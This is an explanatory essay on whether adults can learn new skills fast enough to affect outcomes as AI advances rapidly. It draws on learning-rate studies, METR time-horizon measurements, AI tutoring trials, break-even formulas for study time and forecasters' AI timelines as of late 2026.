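# Whether adult human learning still shapes outcomes during rapid AI progress

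## The argument that people learn too slowly to matter

Some people who expect very capable AI within a few years think that adults can no longer learn fast enough to affect how its arrival turns out. They argue that by the time someone has mastered a new field, AI will have mastered it too, or the important decisions will already have been made. Others reply that the result still depends on what adults understand, decide and can do. The dispute matters for career choices, education and research funding, and people on both sides tend to conflate several different claims.

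Suppose that in late 2026 a 40-year-old contracts lawyer considers spending two years learning how governments can test and inspect AI models, in order to work on AI policy. Two Horizon programmes offer quicker routes. The Horizon Fellowship, an American programme that places people in government offices and think tanks, requires no policy experience and trains its fellows part-time for ten weeks, according to a notice at Rutgers. Applications closed on 30 August, and fellows must be able to start by August 2027. Horizon also offers money and contacts to mid-career professionals who need 3 to 12 months to move into AI policy, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026).

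*Policy career planning* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that AI will be able to automate all AI research in about four years, with roughly a 10% chance that this happens within one. On that timeline, a six-year PhD "seems insane". But its author has also seen many people go from knowing very little to being a top expert in some policy niche within 12 months. The essay explains that policy consists of many small problems, many of them so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and some so narrow that a newcomer can read nearly everything on them in a few months. It doesn't count the people who tried this and failed, so these cases show that learning this fast is possible but reveal little about how likely it is.

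### What the terms mean

In this dispute, human learning means any lasting improvement in a person's knowledge, understanding, judgment or abilities, including a change of belief in response to evidence. People who compare brains with artificial neural networks sometimes use the word more narrowly, for the slow build-up of deep ability in a young brain. In that sense, a 40-year-old has perhaps done most of the learning they will ever do. But a legislator who reads a test result and changes their vote has learned something in the broad sense, and that vote may matter a good deal.

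Lead time is the time between starting to learn something and using it to real effect. It is usually longer than the course of study. The lawyer studies for two years but has a lead time of three or more, because they also have to find a job and colleagues have to begin trusting their advice.

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives some markers, such as AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were bad, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because people planning a career mostly want their plans to produce results before AI reaches it. A person's AI timelines are their probability distribution over the date when such AI arrives, though people often quote a single year. Ord's own distribution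 has a median of 2038, and its central 80% runs from 3 to 100 years away.

Lock-in is a state in which an outcome has become very hard to reverse. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes two ways a society could lock in its values too early. People might hand control to AI they had built around hastily chosen values, or they might use technology to stop themselves or their descendants from seriously considering any others.

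Learning can affect an outcome only until that outcome is locked in, which may happen before or after transformative AI arrives. A treaty or a company's founding structure could fix part of the outcome years earlier. Other parts could stay open for years afterwards if people are still deciding how to use what they have built.

### Where people make the argument

A version of the argument predates the current wave of chatbots. In *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?*, Andy Matuschak and Michael Nielsen (2019) described their work on inventions that widen the range of thoughts a person can think. Writing and Hindu-Arabic numerals are old examples. Their own prototype was an essay on quantum computing with a built-in system to help readers remember it. People often asked them why they did not work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI in all areas)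 or brain-computer interfaces instead.

They answered that AGI is a well-defined goal, whereas the search for better tools for thought is open-ended, and that open-ended searches have produced some of humanity's largest advances. They cited language, which nobody set out to invent, and the computer, which grew out of abstract questions about logic and proof. They also wrote that work on tools for thought would plausibly matter more than work on AGI over the next few decades. Given how much money was already going into AGI, they thought it nearly certain that an extra person or dollar would do more good on tools for thought. In the longer run, they expected the two fields to merge or contribute to each other.

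The first part defends open-ended work as a way of finding things, but doesn't address whether the findings will come in time. Timing matters to the bet because it was about decades, and forecasts of AGI have shortened considerably since 2019. Ord reproduces a graph in which the average forecast for AGI's arrival on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5, within five years. If the shorter forecast is right, most of the decades Matuschak and Nielsen were betting on will come after AGI. Their point about neglect would then apply only to tools that people could build and learn to use before AGI arrives.

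*Tools for thought failure*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes a different complaint, that note-taking systems leave the user to do all the thinking and add clerical work. Gwern thinks the next step should be "systems which can think for the user". If those work well enough, improving the user starts to look like a needlessly indirect way to get the same results.

The same worry about time applies to proposals to raise human intelligence biologically. *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) defends reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology to influence the traits of future children, partly because smarter people might find ways to avoid an AI catastrophe. Its author acknowledges the standard objection that if AGI comes within a decade or two, even a brilliant cohort born today would still be children or would barely have begun to contribute. The author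 concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years, but replies that nobody should be very confident that it will. Current models, the author argues, got most of their abilities by copying what people had already worked out, and people remain well ahead in the fluid intelligence that produces new ideas. The author also uses hazard rates, the chance in each year that AGI arrives given that it has not arrived yet, to illustrate that even if help is far off, getting it a decade sooner would still lower the risk somewhat. A critic can accept all of this and still think the scenarios in which reprogenetics helps are too unlikely to justify the effort.

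Students experience this argument as a feeling that there is no point in learning something because AI already does it better than they ever could. Mobolaji Williams calls this feeling "AI-induced educational nihilism" in *Learning in the Age of AI* (2025). Williams had computer science students particularly in mind, who might ask why they should learn to implement binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list, when a model writes it instantly.

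Williams draws human skills and AI skills as two circles. An educational optimist expects that the AI circle will never completely cover the human one, while a pessimist expects that it eventually will. For the optimist, elementary exercises are useful even though AI does them better, because they are the only way students can learn to do advanced work that AI cannot do.

That defence depends on a forecast of what AI will be unable to do. In December 2025 Williams cited the invention of whole new theories as something AI had not shown it could do, but admitted that nobody knew whether this would last. The more research AI does, the less human work the defence covers. Even then, new human skills would still have some practical value, contrary to the pessimist's conclusion. Williams notes that many people might lack access to AI systems that can do this research. Judges and voters would also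 still have decisions to make, however much more an AI knew about the subject.

### Three claims and how they combine

These versions draw on different claims, and the general argument needs a third that few people spell out:

1. The timing claim: outcomes settle before anyone can use newly learned skills.
2. The replacement claim: AI will do whatever the learner would have done, at least as well.
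3. The influence claim: the outcome would be the same however much the people involved had learned.

The timing claim holds if Congress passes the decisive law on AI testing while the lawyer is still studying. The replacement claim holds if the lawyer finishes in time, but a senator's office gets an equally good memo from an AI model. The influence claim holds if the lawyer finishes in time and writes a memo that no model could match, but the senator votes as party leaders and donors wish.

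The reprogenetics FAQ suggests that a credible plan for reaching abundance through human intelligence would weaken the case for building AGI, but doubts that the effect would be large, because many of the people building AI presumably want money, power or status and would find another justification. If motives like those determine the outcome, better understanding does not change it.

The logic is simple enough to write down. Take a skill *s* and a decision *d*, and let T, R and I stand for the three claims as applied to that pair. Learning *s* makes no difference to *d* if

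T or R or I

is true. One is enough. The general conclusion, that adult learning no longer shapes outcomes, says that this holds for every important pair of skill and decision. It need not be the same claim each time: timing might dispose of the PhD student, replacement of the programmer and influence of the protester. To deny the general conclusion, a defender of learning has to find important cases in which

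not-T and not-R and not-I

is true, so that the skill is ready in time, AI does not supply it anyway, and the decision responds to it.

This makes the general conclusion hard to defend, since a single important exception refutes it. The exception may be of little help to the lawyer, though, who wants to know about their own two years and so needs to know how likely each claim is to hold. If each of the three has an even chance of failing, and the chances are independent, there is one chance in eight that all three fail, as they must for the lawyer's learning to matter. Independence is a poor assumption here, because slow progress in AI would tend to defeat both the timing claim and the replacement claim. If those two always held or failed together, the chance would rise to one in four. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, but they show that someone can deny that any of the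 three claims is certain and still think most learning will make no difference. Someone who thinks this may still choose to study if the decision is important enough.

Two of the claims are easy to accept on too little evidence. The replacement claim requires that AI will actually do the work. If a model could have written an excellent memo but nobody asked it to, it has not replaced anyone's work. The influence claim concerns everyone involved in a decision, so it is much stronger than the observation that one person rarely matters. If the lawyer stays at home, another applicant may take the fellowship and do just as well. The lawyer's choice then makes little difference, but the office still depends on somebody having learned the subject.

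### Wages, personal worth and outcomes

Public versions of the argument often mix the question of whether learning influences outcomes with the questions of whether it earns a wage and whether it is worth having for itself. *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste of time* (Fore, 2025) reports the views of Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team. Tarifi holds that doctorates, law degrees and medical degrees take so long that students may be throwing years away, and that even applying AI to robotics will be a solved problem by the time a new PhD student finishes. This is mainly a claim about timing, though it is partly about replacement. The article presents it alongside salaries and signing bonuses, so readers will naturally take it to mean that the degree will not pay. Tarifi also advises young people to learn to connect deeply with other people and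 with themselves, which is closer to the question of whether learning is worth having for itself.

The answers don't have to agree. A specialist may earn a high salary for work that a colleague or a model would have done equally well, while an unpaid member of a town planning board may learn enough about data centres to swing a vote. Williams also defends learning by saying that it changes the learner, much as making art changes the artist. That defence would hold even if all three claims were true, so it isn't evidence against any of them. *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, an interview with a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, treats wages and influence separately. Todd takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research within a few years and that rapid upheaval will follow, but he still maintains that almost anyone, with or without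 a technical background, can find some way to help steer the transition.

### Why adults are the hard case

The timing claim is strong for children. The reprogenetics FAQ allows 15 to 20 years for them to grow up before they can help, and a commenter on the forum post *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* estimates that an enhanced child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Better schooling would take about as long to help. One participant in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* (2023), an online dialogue about making AI safety researchers more capable, specified adult enhancement only, because timelines seemed too short to raise a new generation.

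Enhancing adults would also be slow. The FAQ points out that nobody has a method that clearly works, that each experiment would take months or years, and that adult brains have lost some of the flexibility of young ones. Even after a successful treatment, a person might need years to develop the new ways of thinking it made possible. The FAQ therefore predicts that adult enhancement will take decades unless there is an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

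Ordinary adult learning requires no such invention. The lawyer already knows how to read statutes and draft clauses, and only has to learn one new subject. Many adults also hold decision-making positions or work closely with people who do. Horizon's new senior fellows typically have 12 or more years of experience and may go straight to advising senior decision-makers, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026). A minister or company director doesn't need to change careers, and if a briefing changes what they believe about a risk, they may be able to act on it within an afternoon.

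So the argument that children will grow up too late to matter is much weaker when applied to adults, and weaker still for those in office. Forethought's research note is compatible with this view. It finds that outreach to school and college students is much less valuable if AI automates its own research by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045, and it suggests that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can act at once should concentrate on the early scenarios. The lawyer is not yet one of those people, and whether they could become one in time depends on how fast an adult can learn.

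## How fast adults learn compared with AI

An adult can learn a fact in a minute but may need ten years to develop the judgment of a good surgeon, so no single figure describes how fast adults learn. AI also improves at different speeds in different kinds of work, but on the tasks researchers measure most often, it now improves far faster than any person could.

### From facts to expert judgment

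People who already understand a subject can change a belief about it almost as quickly as they can learn a fact. In November 2026 some observers who had doubted warnings of runaway AI progress partly changed their minds within weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The most influential new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in earlier years. Others weren't persuaded. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and one sceptic complained that too much was missing.

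Skills take longer because they need practice. The best measurements come from teaching software, which records every attempt a student makes. In 2023 the psychologist Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues analysed 1.3 million attempts by nearly 7,000 learners, from elementary school to college. They split each subject into small components and fitted a simple model to each student's record:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bT

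Here p is the chance that the student gets a task right on the first try, and T is the number of times they have already practised that component. The student's starting knowledge sets a, and b is the gain from each practice. The typical b was 0.09, so each practice raised the odds of a correct answer by about 9%. A typical student began at 65% correct and needed about seven practices to reach 80%.

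Students differed greatly in how much they knew at the start but hardly at all in how fast they improved, which Koedinger's team called an "astonishing regularity". A student with weak starting knowledge (at the 25th percentile) needed about 13 practices to reach 80%, while one with strong starting knowledge (at the 75th) needed about 4. A slow learner (at the 25th percentile for learning speed) needed 8 practices, and a fast one (at the 75th) needed 7.

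Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, found the same pattern in more than 15,000 students. All three work for Carnegie Learning, which sells teaching software. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* is more relevant to adults because it covers two-year colleges, where many students are well past school age. Students with a weak background in mathematics started their chemistry course knowing less but learned at nearly the same rate as the others.

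The claim that everyone learns equally fast is less certain than these results suggest. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) refitted the model to 26 of the 27 original datasets, using only each student's first ten attempts at a component. The estimated spread in learning rates more than doubled in the median dataset. One likely problem is that much of this software moves students on once they succeed, so fast learners leave shorter records. The average learning rate also changed, so the figure of seven practices is rough. But the large differences in starting knowledge remained, and they favour people like the contracts lawyer, whose old field overlaps with the new one.

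Practicing something small seven times may take a quarter of an hour, but a whole job has many components. If it had 2,000, and each needed seven two-minute practices, the learner would need about 470 hours, or 12 weeks of full-time work. The example is invented, but the total is roughly the right length for a short course. Horizon trains its policy fellows part-time for ten weeks. The US State Department allows its diplomats about 30 weeks of full-time study for Spanish and 88 for Mandarin or Arabic. A doctorate commonly takes five or six years. An American doctor spends four years in medical school, then three to seven years in supervised hospital work.

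Expert judgment is the slowest to develop, partly because feedback comes late. Software can tell a student at once that an answer is wrong, but someone who drafts a regulation may wait two years to see its effects, and then struggle to separate them from everything else that happened. Ten years of such work might yield only a few clear lessons. Experts also have more to learn than they used to. Chandar's *Learning is Augmentation* cites work by the economist Ben Jones in which the average age at which great innovators made their breakthroughs rose from about 34 to 40 over the twentieth century. Jones attributes the rise to each generation having to learn more before it can add anything.

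### Why AI improves faster

A company trains an AI model by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It can then copy those weights onto as many computers as it can afford. If the trained model writes good audit reports, every copy can write them from the first day. A human auditor who wants to pass on the same skill has to find students, and each student has to practise.

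Companies can also give a model far more practice than would fit into a human life. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, which may be why the research group Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics. For other skills, companies spend billions of dollars on questions and example answers written by doctors, scientists and other experts. Much of AI's rapid learning therefore starts from knowledge that took people a long time to acquire.

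Many copies of an AI model can work at once. In an Anthropic experiment described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies working around the clock for eight days. They produced a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop. If 1,000 copies ran the whole time, they worked 192,000 hours, roughly a century of full-time work for one person. An hour of a copy's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a programmer's, but the total is longer than any programmer's career.

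AI has also begun to speed up its own development. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) that METR's best guess is that AI help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR estimates the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times for the kinds of task that are easy to measure. Outsiders mostly have to take the 80% figure on trust because of the redactions.

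### The length of tasks AI can complete

The usual measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long human experts need for a task. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the expert. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score all of them.

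In early 2023, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 5 hours and 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Timothy Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). By May, Claude Mythos Preview was completing some tasks of roughly 16 hours (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*). METR regarded any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable because it had too few tasks that the best models failed. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours has since estimated 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models by extrapolating from an internal Anthropic index.

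The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has no such ceiling yet. Epoch reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% reliability. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every 130 days.

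METR's direct measurements give nearly the same figure. The time horizons it measured doubled about every seven months since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The figures agree partly because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had tested, but 131 days is a reasonable figure for the current pace.

If task length doubles every D days, then over L days it grows by a factor of

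2^(L / D)

which gives the following multiples for different lengths of study:

| Length of study | Doubling every 7 months | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-week course | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| One year | 3.3 | 6.9 | 17 |
| Two years | 11 | 48 | 300 |
| Five-year doctorate | 380 | 16,000 | 1.5 million |

The choice of doubling time hardly matters over a 12-week course, but it matters enormously over five years. If a student signs up because AI can't yet do some task, AI will probably still have trouble with tasks several times longer when the course ends. Over five years, even rounding makes a large difference. Using METR's exact figure for the whole period, 196 days, instead of the rounded seven months raises the projected increase in task length from 380-fold to about 640-fold.

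The bottom row shouldn't be read as a forecast, because it assumes that a trend measured over about three years will continue for another five. Growth of 16,000-fold from 16 hours would also give tasks that take one person about 125 years of full-time work, which nobody could time.

### Where people still learn better

Seven practices is very little by the standards of AI training. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued that this ability to learn from little experience is what makes human workers valuable. Patel described a dinner at which a biologist mentioned having to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently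 and nobody will build a training programme for every small task in every laboratory. In Patel's view, a new employee learns such a task from a few corrections, and most jobs consist of hundreds of these tasks.

Patel also thought the companies' heavy spending on teaching models skills such as spreadsheets in advance made little sense if the models would soon learn on the job as people do. One reply is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having each copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepted this for browsers and other common tools but thought its proponents underestimated how much of a job is specific to one company. Patel thought human-level learning on the job might take another 5 to 10 years. By November 2026, Patel's timelines for AI as a whole had shortened considerably.

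Models can already learn some things from what they read during a task, but they generally lose them when the task ends unless someone saves notes or retrains the model. So although copying a model spreads its trained skills quickly, it doesn't automatically spread what the model learned on the job. Patel thought that if copies could merge what each had learned at work, they would be far more powerful than anything yet built.

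Late-2026 models have weakened parts of the argument. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. There seemed to be no public instructions, so the model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the joystick, and wrote six games that worked on the first attempt. A capable new employee would learn an unfamiliar machine in much the same way. Patel had also cited robotics, where people need very little training to operate a robot by remote control but AI needed vast amounts of data. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for the previous version, and some of its gains were on tasks Anthropic had never explicitly trained it to do. However, controlling simulated arms is still much easier than working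 in an unfamiliar real kitchen.

The models do less well when they have to work out what an organisation wants. Epoch's staff tested AI on their own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models scored 65% on average. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out shortly afterwards. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither they nor four other models met the standard for an employee.

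*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update to its tests, during which METR found a similar limit. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But this gap in judgment is closing. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models' designs had been clearly below it a year earlier.

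Using internal company figures, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real work tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. An estimate from benchmark scores would be too long by a factor of 41 for Google and 33 for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and broken tools, so it depends on some guesswork.

Part of that 33-fold gap reflects what people learn on the job, and this could explain much of it, though not all. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, much like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knows the project may finish up to ten times faster, and by their time the same work would count as a much shorter task.

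A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so AI would close it in 22 months if it doubled every 131 days in real offices, as it does on benchmarks. In Naam's data, however, OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. A few months of data from one company can't establish how fast AI improves in real offices generally. For now, someone who learns a particular organisation well has an advantage that the time-horizon figures don't measure.

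### Can AI help adults learn faster?

The economist Bharat Chandar used Claude to work through a university syllabus on deep learning, the method behind modern AI, asking questions about each section until the ideas made sense. Chandar estimates that this took a week instead of months. There was no test of what Chandar had learned, and feeling that one understands a subject is a poor guide to whether one can use it. There was also no comparison group, and someone with 25 years of schooling is unusually good at being taught.

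Trials give firmer evidence, though mostly from students. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in an interactive class, in a randomly assigned order. The median student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in 49 minutes rather than the 60 minutes of class. The difference was between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for education research. But students were tested straight after the lessons, so the trial didn't measure what they could still do without help a month later. The instructors had also given the tutor worked solutions in advance, and such solutions don't exist yet for the newest problems in AI policy.

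People who let AI do their exercises may learn less. The most useful trial for this dispute would teach mid-career adults a professional skill, then test them without AI several months later, ideally on real work.

Even a very good AI tutor would shorten only part of the lead time. If it doubled the speed of the lawyer's two years of study, a three-year lead time would fall to two years. Even if study took no time, one year would remain. The lawyer may save more time by learning less before starting and picking up the rest at work, while also building trust.

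### Speed and deadlines

The multiples in the table compare AI with its own past. They don't measure what the lawyer can do after a year of study, or what a particular decision requires. Suppose a Senate committee will vote on AI testing in nine months and the lawyer can give useful advice after six. The lawyer will be ready in time whether AI's task length has doubled by then or increased tenfold, while a student who learns twice as fast but starts after the vote can't affect it. The lawyer can affect the vote if the committee is willing to listen and doesn't get equally good advice elsewhere.

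The speed of AI progress still affects the lawyer's chances. Faster progress makes it more likely that a model will give the same advice first, and it may force the committee to vote sooner. A slow learner can plan for an earlier vote by choosing something with a short lead time, but needs some idea of how long the opportunity will last.

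## Whether a new skill can pay off before AI transforms the world

Although nobody knows how long the opportunity will last, the lawyer can decide whether to study by estimating two things: the chance that transformative AI arrives before the new skill is ready, and how much more the lawyer could do with the skill if there is time. The timing claim is only about the first estimate, and a large enough gain can make the course worth starting despite the risk that AI arrives first.

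### When to prepare and when to work

Toby Ord argued in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, that an hour of work on reducing existential risk can be worth far more in one decade than in another. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster.

The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that another danger was worse, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

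Other kinds of work do more good early. Course setting means finding out that a whole effort is heading the wrong way, and the sooner people change direction, the less work they waste. Growth means using labour now to get more of it later. Ord thought that an hour spent building a young movement could well produce a hundred hours of future work. Early work also helps when a job has serial depth, meaning stages that people can't do in parallel, like the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples seemed to need a head start of only a couple of years.

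Adult learning is a form of self-improvement, which covers any lasting gain in ability that takes little upkeep. Learning a skill early is more useful because it leaves more time to use it. The value of general skills depends less on predicting which problems will matter, since people can apply them to whichever ones do.

Ord therefore advised people to spend more of the next decade preparing and to leave more of the specialised research for later. The advice relied on a survey in which the experts' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. That decade ended in 2024, and Ord's median for transformative AI is now only 12 years away. By the same reasoning, general learning is still the better choice when a threat is distant, but on Ord's schedule people should already be shifting towards direct work.

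### A break-even rule

To calculate how much learning must raise someone's output to be worth the time, suppose they do 1 unit of useful work a year. If they stop working for L years to learn, they can then do m units a year. Only work done before transformative AI arrives counts.

With a constant hazard rate h, the chance that AI has not arrived after t years is e^(−ht). Over all future years, this person can expect to do 1/h units of useful work without learning, and

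m × e^(−hL) / h

units if they learn first. Learning produces more if

m > e^(hL)

The factor e^(−hL) is the chance that AI has still not arrived when the learner finishes. A constant hazard rate also means that the learner can then expect as much time ahead as they had at the start, so the gain in output only has to make up for the chance of finishing too late. (Here h is a continuous rate. A rate of 0.1 means a 9.5% chance of arrival within a year, and 0.35 means a 30% chance.)

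Now suppose everyone knows that AI will arrive in exactly T years. The learner has T − L years left after studying, so learning pays if

m > T / (T − L)

and never pays if L is as long as T or longer. The table gives the smallest value of m at which learning breaks even.

| Time spent learning | AI in 10 years on average (h = 0.1) | AI in exactly 10 years | AI in 2.9 years on average (h = 0.35) | AI in exactly 3 years |
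|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Two years | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 3.00 |
| Five years | 1.65 | 2.00 | 5.75 | never |

The timing claim always holds only in the bottom right corner, where the date is certain and falls before the learner finishes. If the date is uncertain and three years away on average, a five-year doctorate is still worthwhile for anyone whose output it would multiply by six. A sixfold increase is a lot to expect from a doctorate, though perhaps not for someone who starts out unable to do the work at all. With the same average, a one-year course needs to raise output by only 42%. So anyone who says that adults in general will learn too late must be almost sure of an early date or think that learning adds little.

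### Complications for a real learner

For the lawyer, one unit should stand for the most useful work they could start now, such as helping a policy group with its drafting, and not for last year's contracts, which had no effect on AI policy. If the most useful work available now would achieve little, even a long course can be worth taking.

Few adults have to stop work entirely in order to learn. If the learner keeps up a share s of their usual output while studying, the condition becomes

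m > s + (1 − s) × e^(hL)

At h = 0.35, two years of full-time study have to double a person's output, while two years of study for a fifth of the working week have to raise it by only about 20%. But part-time students learn less in the same period, so m will also be smaller.

If half the people who take a two-year course come away no more productive than before, the multiple the others need rises from 1.22 to 1.44 at h = 0.1. Retirement matters less for a course of this length. For a 40-year-old who will stop working at 65, the multiple rises from 1.22 to 1.25.

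The value of a year's work may itself change. In the 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord points out that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so direct work done now gets an extra multiplier. In some cases, Ord thinks, this matters more than the chance of finishing after AI arrives. If the value of a unit of work falls at a rate g as more people join the field, the condition becomes

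m > e^((h + g)L)

With h = 0.1 and g = 0.2, a two-year course needs a multiple of 1.82. Nearsightedness makes g smaller, and could even make it negative, because people who wait can aim their work better. People should hurry if they think the field is about to fill up with talented people, but they have more reason to study if they think nobody yet knows what would help.

The formulas also assume useful work is done at a steady rate, which doesn't fit work meant to influence a single vote on a fixed date. A course that teaches something usable every few months is safer than one that becomes useful only at the end, and it lets the learner stop if the forecasts change.

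### Planning without a date

Ord's 2026 essay applies similar reasoning to writing a book. Ord allows about five years for an author to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it and act. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within those five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. By the break-even rule, the book has to be 1.25 times as valuable as a project that takes effect immediately.

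Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, for fear that AGI was too close. Many people working on those risks have told Ord that the book inspired them to start. Ord also helped found Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate part of their income and has gained more than 10,000 members in 17 years. Ord chose these examples because they went well, and they come from years in which transformative AI didn't arrive, so they are good evidence that a slow project can have a very large payoff but weak evidence of how often that happens. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

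Ord's larger point is that planners should use the whole range of credible dates. Suppose a person thinks h is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35. To break even, five years of study would need a multiple of 1.28 if AI progress is slow and 5.75 if it is fast. If the person doesn't know which to expect, the break-even multiple is 1.42, far below the midpoint, because most of the working years they can expect lie in the slow scenario. For a 40-year-old who will retire at 65, the multiple is 1.66.

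This result depends on counting a year's work equally in both scenarios. If AI comes quickly, few people will have prepared, and each year of competent work may matter more. If a year's work in that scenario is five times as valuable, the break-even value rises from 1.42 to 1.90. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord accepted that work aimed at early arrival has advantages of this kind, and thought that governments still give it too little attention.

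Ord suggests that some people specialise in preparing for AI to transform the world soon and others in preparing for it to happen later. If experts disagree about whether a volcano will erupt within one year or ten, the town below it needs an evacuation plan for the early eruption and earthworks for the late one. Ord's advice about distant dates also affects what to study. By 2035 the leading companies, the technology and the political order may all be different, so a lawyer who plans to spend five years learning should avoid focusing entirely on the details of today's rules.

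### Forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

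Much of the difference comes from what Erdil calls a software-only singularity. AI would find ways to use a fixed stock of computers more efficiently, the improved AI would find more, and this loop might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability within three years. Kokotajlo thinks companies will more likely than not fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably speed up a lot.

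Other forecasters have moved their predictions earlier since METR published its assessment of Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an update in which the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Patel, the podcast's host, expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

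The forecasts concern different events, so the dates aren't directly comparable. Each does imply a hazard rate, however, and therefore a break-even value for someone starting two years of full-time study on the day of the forecast:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Break-even multiple for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | 20% within five years | 1.1 |
| Ege Erdil | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | 1.2 |
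| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Over 1.9 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year | 2.3 |
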